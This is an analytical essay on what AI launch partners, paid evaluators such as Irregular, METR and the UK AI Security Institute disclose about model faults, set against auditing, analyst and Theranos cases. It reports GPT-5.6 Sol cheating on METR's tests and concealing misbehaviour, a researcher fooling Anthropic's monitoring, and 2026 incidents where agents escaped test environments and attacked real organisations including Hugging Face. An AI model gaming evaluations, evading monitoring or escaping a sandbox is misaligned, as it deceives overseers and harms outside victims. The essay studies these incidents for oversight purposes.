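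By the time a fault becomes public in this way, the developer has at least partly fixed it in a better model that it wants to sell. The information still helps companies that haven't switched, since switching can take weeks and some will keep the old model much longer. A warning in July would have helped them more than a comparison in September, but Deloitte may not have had a warning to give, since it may have tested Opus 5 only as a baseline for the new model.

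Partners also have different incentives when they criticise an outgoing model rather than a current one. A customer that describes the old model's faults helps the developer sell the new one and justifies its own decision to upgrade. Neither company has much reason to play the faults down, and both could be tempted to exaggerate them. In the earlier Bayesian comparison, a partner's criticism was strong evidence because partners seldom criticised a sound model. Criticising an outgoing model carries almost no risk for the partner, so a reader should treat that criticism more like a rival's, which can be true but comes from a company with an interest in finding fault.

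### Scores that partners publish

Some partners publish measurements as well as opinions. A score below 100% provides some information about a model's failures even if the company presents it as praise, although readers have to infer some of what it implies.

Carl Bennett, Deloitte Consulting's chief information officer, said that Opus 5.5 caught 72% of known bugs at its lowest effort setting, against 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. If a piece of code contained five bugs and Opus 5.5 had an independent 72% chance of catching each, it would catch all five about 19% of the time, compared with about 6% at Opus 5's rate. A company that relied on Opus 5.5 alone to check its code would therefore let through at least one bug in about four out of five such cases.

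The quotation omits the number of bugs. If there were 50, Opus 5.5 would have found 36 and Opus 5 would have found 28, a gap of eight that could be partly due to luck. If there were 500, the gap would be 80, and luck would be unlikely to explain it. Bennett also reported fewer false alarms but did not say how many.

Even an exact count would cover only the bugs Deloitte already knew about. Suppose the code contained 100 known bugs and 50 undiscovered ones. If the model caught 72 of the known bugs but only 10 of the others, its true success rate would be 82 out of 150, or about 55%. Bugs that human reviewers overlooked may well be harder for a model too, so the published rate could be too high for the bugs that matter most.

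Harvey reported that Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on BigLaw Bench and got full marks on 40% of the tasks. If the overall score is the average across tasks, the model averaged about 84% on the rest. The score doesn't show whether it lost marks for, say, a clumsy paragraph or an invented clause, a difference that would matter a great deal to a lawyer.

Small differences can also sound impressive in a quotation. In OpenAI's second post, Serena Ge, chief executive of the data company Datacurve, praised Astra for setting a record of 74% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's table of results gives Astra 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8%. Astra did set the record, but by 0.3 of a percentage point, and both models missed about a quarter of the available marks.

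Zapier, which sells software for connecting other companies' apps, provides more useful information. It keeps a public leaderboard for AutomationBench and tested Opus 5.5 on the benchmark during early access, according to Anthropic, which reported the result at release. Because Zapier publishes scores for models from competing developers, readers can make the comparison that the launch quotations avoid. OpenAI's own table contains these AutomationBench scores:

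| Model | AutomationBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |

The best of these models scored well under 50%, which is hard to guess from the customers' quotations. Zapier can publish such figures at less risk than a company whose product depends on one developer, and a widely used leaderboard brings it attention. Developers have a reason to cooperate because each hopes to rank first.

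AutomationBench, however, uses a different sense of failure from the one used so far. Anthropic noted that Zapier ran Opus 5.5 without a fallback model (a second model that takes over when a safeguard blocks the first) and counted such blocks as failures. That is reasonable for a customer who wants the task done, but it means a model that stops could get the same score as one that sends a client's file to the wrong person, and only the second failure is something outsiders urgently need to know about.

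### Microsoft and Grok 4

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft was preparing to sell Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, through Azure AI Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. Days before xAI introduced Grok 4 in July, the Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X, Elon Musk's social network. Microsoft red-teamed the new model throughout July.

*Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) summarises a report by The Verge in which one source described some of the first red-team reports on Grok 4 as "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for a small number of Azure AI Foundry customers instead of offering the model to all of them. It had moved much faster earlier that year, when it added DeepSeek's R1 and then had Grok 3 ready for its developer conference in May. Microsoft declined to give a statement from a named spokesperson about its plans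 for Grok 4.

Two words from an anonymous source are weak evidence. The first red-team reports on any model may be ugly, and nobody outside Microsoft could compare these with its reports on other models. The source may also have had a motive to criticize the model, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Musk was suing both companies.

The private preview is better evidence that Microsoft was worried, because the preview delayed sales to most of its customers. But Microsoft might have been just as cautious if its tests had gone well, because the Hitler posts were public and a cloud company would not want similar ones to appear in its business customers' products.

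Later in 2025 Microsoft made Grok 4 available to all Azure AI Foundry customers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* mentions the private preview and suggests that Grok's earlier behaviour may have been a reason for the caution. In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that Grok 4 "undeniably has exceptional performance" and included performance results from its own benchmarking service. It also wrote that it had put the model through a suite of safety tests and compliance checks, but it left those results out of the announcement and referred readers to a model card for safety information.

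Microsoft overstated how much text Grok 4 could handle. It wrote that the model could take in all of Shakespeare's plays at once and answer questions that connected them, but the same announcement gave the model's limit as 128,000 tokens, which is roughly 96,000 words of ordinary English. The plays run to more than 800,000 words, so the model could hold about four of them. The mistake is harmless, but it favoured the product, and Microsoft had been testing the model for weeks.

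Microsoft added a warning, which none of the six customers did in September 2026. It told businesses that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and that they should monitor its answers and add their own checks. It also promised to keep hardening the model and to disclose new safety scores. Microsoft did not describe what the model was likely to do wrong, so although a customer who knew about the July reports might have read this as a serious caution, anyone else could take it for the general advice that comes with most AI products.

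The warning also helped sell Azure. Microsoft's content filter was on by default and included in the price, so customers who worried about Grok had a reason to buy it from Microsoft. A vague warning works better for that purpose than a specific one, which might lead customers to choose another model.

A specific account would have been most useful to people who bought Grok 4 from Oracle or directly from xAI. Microsoft's announcement leaves open whether xAI corrected the faults that Microsoft's testers found or Microsoft relied on its filter to catch them. A correction by xAI would have benefited these customers too. The filter would have given Azure's customers some protection, but Oracle's and xAI's would have needed to find the same faults themselves.

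## Paid and independent testers, and the test intrusions of 2026

Microsoft tested Grok 4 for weeks, but it was also preparing to sell the model. Some outsiders, including the security company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do), get models early only to test them. None of them sells the models afterwards, so they should find it easier than Microsoft to talk about what went wrong.

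Some evidence on whether they do came in the summer of 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that Irregular ran, and the institute had an incident in its own tests.

### Who pays, who grants access and who approves the text

| | Cloud partner, such as Microsoft | Irregular | METR | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
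| Who pays? | Its own customers | Developers, and investors | Donors | The British government |
| Who grants early access? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who may publish? | The partner, within its contract | Irregular, which let its customers speak first in 2026 | METR, within a non-disclosure agreement | The institute, which published its own incident report |
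| Who sees the text or the news first? | The developer, if the contract requires its permission | The affected customers | For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff | In its own incident, OpenAI heard shortly before the public |
| What does it lose if a launch goes badly? | Sales, and the value of any stake | Future work, if the client blames it | No sales, but perhaps future access | No sales, but perhaps future access |

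All four depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, so even METR and the institute, which don't need its money, risk losing that access if they speak out.

AI companies give METR extensive access, which it could lose. METR told its donors in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies use them. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on a small scale without permission, but that they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

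Some of METR's evidence came from incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, so a nonprofit with good access can publish information that would otherwise stay private. Writing about four companies at once probably helped, because none looked much worse than its competitors and none had much reason to be the one that shut METR out.

Developers also depend on testers, because there are few good ones. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report, quotes an AI executive who names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to run security tests at the highest level. Irregular has about 35 employees. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working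 with it after the intrusions. This suggests that a scarce tester can keep its clients after a serious mistake. Irregular had avoided embarrassing its clients, so the case doesn't show whether a tester could keep a client it had embarrassed.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It opened with a note on its independence, explaining that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

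METR had tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for it. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In some tasks it exploited weaknesses in the test to find the hidden answers instead of doing the work, and METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same set-up. The result then depended on how METR counted the cheating:

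| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the resulting estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that none of the three estimates was a robust measurement.

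METR wrote in a post that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, a conclusion it based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI can't have wanted this in print while it was introducing the model, but it approved the post, so its review did not let through only praise. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it.

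According to METR, however, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the level of AI self-improvement that OpenAI calls Critical. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, because its own measurement had failed. If confidential scores had suggested danger, METR would have needed OpenAI's consent to say so. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

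METR found the cheating partly reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much misbehaviour, the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. METR acknowledged that a future model that misbehaved much less might therefore worry it more, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This reasoning is consistent, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to tell METR about its internal incidents. METR added that nobody can check for such hiding in an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

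### A victim sets off the search

Irregular's tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The developers' models were told they had no internet connection, but some of the test machines were connected. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The alarm was first raised by Hugging Face, not by anyone involved in these tests. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

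State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own products were responsible. The attorneys general were building a case against OpenAI, but OpenAI's later technical report also says that the company found this out after Hugging Face's announcement, and dates the discovery to 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day, in a post that presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident.

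Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations, but it had still not reached one of them when it published its account on 30 July.

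Irregular then told the other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had notified it on 29 July. Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, reported a Meta spokesperson's statement that the company had learned of the case from Irregular. Google was the last to confirm. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, wrote on 19 September that Google had confirmed to the press that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July.

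Anthropic was therefore the first to notice the fault in Irregular's tests. This is Anthropic's own claim and it flatters the company, but Irregular also told CNBC that Anthropic had flagged the problem first. That is an uncomfortable admission for a company whose business is watching models in tests.

Without the attack on Hugging Face, the fault might have lasted much longer. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic at first dated the earliest incident to April. In September it added a fourth case, from January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The same article dates Meta's incident to early July. If those dates are right, models had been getting out of Irregular's tests for about six months.

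### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and traced its first three incidents to six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Irregular put the rate across its own advanced simulations at less than 1 in 10,000 and said the problems usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns.

Testers usually read their transcripts, but they can't read 141,006 of them. Someone who read 300 at random would have about a 1.3% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later cited time pressure as part of the explanation.

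The search was even harder because every transcript described a hacking exercise, so a program that looks for signs of hacking would be of little use. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular compared the task to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack".

That explains why Irregular could miss an attack in a transcript, but not why it failed to notice that its machines were online. A tester can check the connection before the test starts and watch for traffic leaving the test network without reading what the model wrote. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies should have checked the connections beforehand and watched the logs in real time. It had its own transcripts from April but did not find the intrusions until late July, when it learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

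These cases weaken the idea that the developer will see a pattern first because it has the most complete records. Anthropic had no reason to search its records for this particular fault, while Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its own systems without having any of OpenAI's records.

### What Irregular told the public

By 7 August three developers had named Irregular. When a reporter then asked whether any other companies were affected, an Irregular spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said that there were no open issues.

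A refusal like this can be stronger evidence than a partner's ordinary silence, because Irregular clearly had access to the answer. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that other clients were affected. If a firm with more cases would refuse to answer 95% of the time, and a firm with no more cases would refuse 40% of the time because it could just say no, the refusal raises the estimate to about 70%. But a security company might refuse all questions about its clients by policy. If a firm with no more cases would refuse 90% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 51%.

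Irregular had at least one more affected client, Google. An honest answer on 7 August would have revealed, six weeks before Google's cases became public, that another developer was involved. Irregular could have given the number of affected clients without naming them, unless its contracts forbade even that.

Later in August, Irregular published its own account of one exercise, in which the name it had invented for a fictional company turned out to match a real web domain. It also announced more manual review of what models do in tests and a new internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It did not name the developers or give the total number of incidents or their dates. Irregular said all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario".

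Anthropic's account doesn't fit that description, because Anthropic said each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. All the cases may have had the same cause, an internet connection that should have been closed, but one cause can produce several intrusions with different victims. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that an outside reader could not test anything in the post.

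Two other critics in the article work for security companies, so they may gain when a well-funded firm in their field looks careless. The Record also criticized Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular says in the account on its website that it made sure they were notified. Irregular may have added the statement later, or the reporter may have missed it.

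Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish until after "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their own processes. A reader in August would naturally have taken this to mean that every affected developer had commented publicly, but Google had not. Later in the post, Irregular made a different claim, that the delay allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Perhaps "relevant" covered only customers affected by the one exercise that Irregular described in detail. Whatever Irregular meant, its first statement gave readers a false impression that happened to suit Google.

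By saying little, Irregular was probably putting its clients' interests ahead of the public's to some extent, but it was also protecting itself. It had left the connection open, its tests had harmed outsiders who never agreed to take part, and a full count would have given lawyers and competitors something to use against it. Microsoft was in a similar position with Bing in 2023. Because Irregular would have had reasons to say little even if its clients had wanted it to speak, its conduct is poor evidence of how a paid evaluator behaves when the fault is entirely the developer's.

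Calling the intrusions one issue also helped the developers. Constantin pointed out that four companies each losing control of a model would be a story about what AI can now do, while one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. The second version is closer to the truth about the cause and much less alarming to a developer's customers.

Google may have kept quiet partly because it thought Anthropic had already disclosed the issue and there was nothing to add, though this is a guess about its motives. But the public did not yet know that Gemini was involved, that it had entered three companies' systems, or that the list of affected developers was incomplete.

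### The UK institute reports on itself

The UK AI Security Institute also had to explain its own mistake. From 25 to 28 July 2026 it ran a security exercise in which it gave AI agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The agents had targeted real people and organisations outside the exercise, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

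AISI's public report was far more specific than Irregular's. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and attributed 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's post about the same incident identified the source of the other 17 only as "another lab". According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the agents' attempts failed and caused no real-world harm as far as the institute knew.

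The institute also accepted part of the blame. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". According to OpenAI, the institute had not told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the institute's runs and in roughly 0.004% of the runs Anthropic searched. The two rates aren't comparable, because the institute gave every agent in a hard exercise a working internet connection, while Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test and includes runs in which Claude could have reached the internet but never did. Still, the higher rate helps explain why the institute noticed within three days.

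Irregular and the institute had both made mistakes in setting up their tests, but the institute was much more open about its own, perhaps because it has no paying clients to consult. Its mistakes were also easier to disclose. Its agents' attempts had failed, while models in Irregular's tests had obtained data and credentials from real organisations, with possible legal consequences. By the time the institute published, Anthropic had also shown that a laboratory could admit to such an incident and continue its work. The institute's independence would be better tested if it ran a test correctly and found a serious fault in a model that a developer was about to release.

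### Days from knowledge to disclosure

The table counts from the day each organisation learned of an incident to the day it first told the public.

| Organisation | Role | Learned | Told the public | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | 11 July at the earliest | 16 July | At most 5 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Developer | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | Developer that found the fault | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | 6 to 7 |
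| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Developer that Irregular told | 29 July | 4 August | 6 |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Developer that Irregular told | Late July | 5 August | About 5 to 9 |
| Google, Irregular's tests | Developer that Irregular told | Late July | About 18 September | About 49 to 53 |
| Irregular | Paid evaluator | 27 July | Own account in mid-August | About 18 or more |
| UK AI Security Institute | State tester | 28 July | By 4 August | At most 7 |
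| OpenAI, institute's tests | Developer that the institute told | 3 August | 4 August | 1 |

The ranges for Meta and Google assume that Irregular told them between 27 July, the day Anthropic told Irregular, and 31 July. Irregular's row measures the time until the company published its own account, although its spokesperson had already answered some questions.

The table is weak evidence that victims and public bodies are quicker than paid evaluators, because it includes only one victim, one state tester and one paid evaluator, Irregular. Even if role made no difference, Irregular would have a 2 in 9 chance of being among the two slowest. Meta and Google had the same role and the same evaluator, and were notified at about the same time, but Google took at least five times as long. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between roles.

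Each disclosure also affected the other companies. Once Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, reporters knew which company to ask about, and Irregular's other clients could expect questions. This sharply raised the chance that the fault would surface anyway, a factor in the earlier disclosure rule, for all of them. OpenAI and Meta spoke publicly within a week. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta blamed its evaluation partner, an explanation that Anthropic's disclosure had made easier to believe. Google kept its cases out of the news for about another six weeks, probably helped by Irregular's refusal to discuss other clients.

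A quick announcement can also be incomplete. Anthropic published within a week but had found only three of its four cases. Meta first issued a short statement and promised a full account later. By November it had said that its model accessed information and changed a website's database, and that its security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. Google's delay might have been excusable if the company had used the time to publish a thorough report, but its cases came out through the press.

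The table omits undisclosed incidents, so it probably makes all these organisations look quicker to disclose than they are. If another of Irregular's clients learned of an intrusion in July and still hasn't disclosed it, its delay is already longer than Google's.

None of the accounts mentions a cloud partner, integrator or launch customer noticing the intrusions either. They had little chance to, because the tests ran on closed systems and used models with some safeguards switched off. Their absence from the accounts therefore isn't evidence that they would have kept quiet. Hugging Face comes closest to a commercial witness, but when it spoke on 16 July it did not yet know that the attacker was OpenAI's, so it did not have to decide whether to publicly accuse a major AI developer.

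## Evidence from auditing, finance and product safety

The disclosures of 2026 involved one paid evaluator and one state tester, far too few to show how much a witness's income affects what it reports. Economists have measured this effect in older industries, which have many more witnesses and where someone can check afterwards who was right. Two large companies have also been in roughly the position of an integrator with a faulty model. The pharmacy chain Walgreens offered a supplier's blood tests that did not work as promised, and the carmaker Ford sold vehicles with a supplier's tyres that came apart.

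### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

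Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules and, for the other 233, chosen at random, changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
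- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know that this could happen. They had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while the colleges found levels above the limit at 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, where a result attracts little attention, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings.

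The next table combines the researchers' estimates for all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never failed a plant that deserved to pass.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Largest share of the auditors' passes that could be genuine | 66% | 92% |

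A pass under the old system was therefore very weak evidence that a reading was really within the limit, raising the chance from 56% to 66% at best. Under the new system, a pass could raise it from 62% to 92%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. The plants also responded by polluting less on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those were the plants that the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their electricity.

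Because the researchers made the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers had no comparison group of plants that got the other changes without the bonus. Only about 70% of plants filed an audit in a given year. Over a longer period, the colleges might also have started to collude with the auditors.

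Under the old system, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. These rules achieved little while nobody repeated the measurements.

Evidence about assessors paid by the party they assess applies most directly to paid evaluators such as Irregular. An integrator instead pays the developer, but the developer still decides who gets the next model early, much as a Gujarati plant decided who would audit it the next year.

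Unlike the auditors, who had a legal duty to send their readings to a regulator, most AI partners have no duty to report a failure to anyone outside the developer. Their accounts are also harder to check. The colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but a rare model fault is much harder to reproduce, so checking a partner's account would require its original transcripts or a very large number of new ones.

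### Banks that recommend the shares they sell

An investment bank is a closer match for a cloud partner. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, so it earns money from the sale and then publishes an opinion about the company.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped win such business could get bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who did not. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo setting out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

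To see whether this affected the advice, Michaely and Womack took 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and collected the recommendations that analysts made in each company's first year. There were 214 recommendations to buy. The returns below are averages, measured against shares in companies of similar size:

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to buy | 112 | 102 |
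| Return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return up to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the shares that underwriters recommended had done 18.4 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts. The gap was still 15.5 points after the researchers allowed for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. The underwriters also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which is when a client most needs support. Analysts told investors to sell only three times, and never when they worked for the underwriter.

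To check whether poor analysts at some banks explained the result, Michaely and Womack compared each bank with itself. Of 14 banks, 12 gave better advice about companies that other banks had taken public than about companies they had taken public themselves. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either kind, 12 or more of the 14 would have shown this pattern less than 1% of the time.

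Prices rose less when the advice came from the underwriter, so investors may have been suspicious, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If they did discount the advice, they did not discount it enough, because the shares went on to do badly. Readers of launch quotations could easily make the same mistake, because they know that a launch customer has reasons to be kind but don't know how much to discount the praise.

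The study is less clear about motive. An underwriter may exaggerate to please a client, or it may have won the job because it honestly thought more highly of the company than other banks did. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals to choose between these explanations. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. Their answers are evidence of what insiders believed, and they gave them after reading in the questionnaire that the recommendations were biased.

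Developers probably face the same ambiguity with their partners. A company that already likes a developer's models is more likely to become an early user, so its praise can be sincere but too generous. Removing the financial incentive would not correct this bias.

Like the analysts' banks, cloud partners share in the revenue from a launch. The comparison is weaker for integrators that release a product on the same day. But anyone could check an analyst's opinion against the share price within a year, and nobody keeps a similar record for companies that endorse AI models. Investors could also read opinions from other banks' analysts, while outsiders cannot test an unreleased model to offer a second opinion.

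A similar comparison might be possible for AI. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and also sells models from xAI and other developers. Researchers could compare what Microsoft says about each model at launch with the faults users report later. They would need many more launches than there have been so far.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Auditors and analysts at least publish something, so researchers can compare it with the truth. It is harder to measure how often a business partner speaks up when it could say nothing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, approached the question from the other end, by asking who first exposed the large frauds that did become public. (The Journal of Finance published the study in 2010.)

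They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought against American companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the events that exposed the alleged fraud. In the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

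In 64 cases the company's own management or board brought the problem out. The other 152 divide as follows, according to the summary in Business Ethics (2010):

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
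| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Clients and competitors together exposed seven or eight frauds. They are counted together, although a client may lose a supplier by speaking while a competitor may gain customers. The share for clients alone could be anything from zero to 5%. Banks, which often knew these companies well, exposed none. They may have quietly refused to work with companies they suspected, which would be exit in Hirschman's sense and would not show up in news articles.

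Whether the 5% figure means that clients rarely speak up depends on how often they knew about the fraud. If a client knew in all 152 cases, clients exposed at most one in 20 of the frauds they knew about. If a client knew in only 20 cases, they may have exposed more than a third. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody recorded the clients who knew and kept quiet. The AI record also lacks information on partners who knew about a failure and kept quiet.

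The results for auditors better show what a witness risks by speaking. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. This is a rare measurement of something like A, the expected loss from being denied access in the earlier disclosure rule. For the contract-review company, speaking added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing access worth 30 units, so A was 3. If speaking instead added 35 percentage points, as it apparently did for auditors, A would be 10.5, and disclosure would beat silence only if the fault had more than an 82% chance of surfacing anyway.

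That calculation is weak evidence because the 50% comes from eight lost clients among only about 16 auditors that exposed a fraud. An auditor may also be glad to leave a client it has caught cheating, while an integrator usually wants to keep using the model.

A duty to speak may have increased the share of frauds that auditors detected. In October 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new standard gave American auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. The scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standard can't account for all of the increase. Money also seems to matter. In healthcare, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

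Speaking up harmed employees too. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

The sample contains only frauds that someone exposed, and because the companies settled, the courts never established that they had committed fraud. Fraud also differs from a model failure because the company normally knows about it and hides it. A developer may be unaware of a fault until a partner reports it, and in that case a private report is far more useful than it would be to a company committing fraud. The fear of losing a valuable relationship applies in both settings, but most AI partners feel it without having an auditor's duty to counter it.

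### Walgreens and Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up led by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run dozens of medical tests on a tiny sample of blood. Walgreens wanted to offer the tests in its shops and asked Johns Hopkins University to help evaluate them. Holmes visited the university with a machine and thick binders of data, according to California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation. A scientist told her that his researchers needed a device to try in their own laboratory, and she agreed to provide one.

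Theranos never sent it, according to *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong* in Becker's Hospital Review. Walgreens eventually obtained a prototype, but it gave results such as "high" or "low" instead of numbers, which made them hard to compare with those from ordinary tests.

Walgreens had also hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. John Carreyrou, one of the Journal's reporters on the story, later wrote that Theranos would not show Hunter its laboratory or let him compare its results with a conventional laboratory's. Hunter warned Walgreens that something was wrong. Theranos then asked Walgreens to keep him out of their meetings, and Walgreens agreed.

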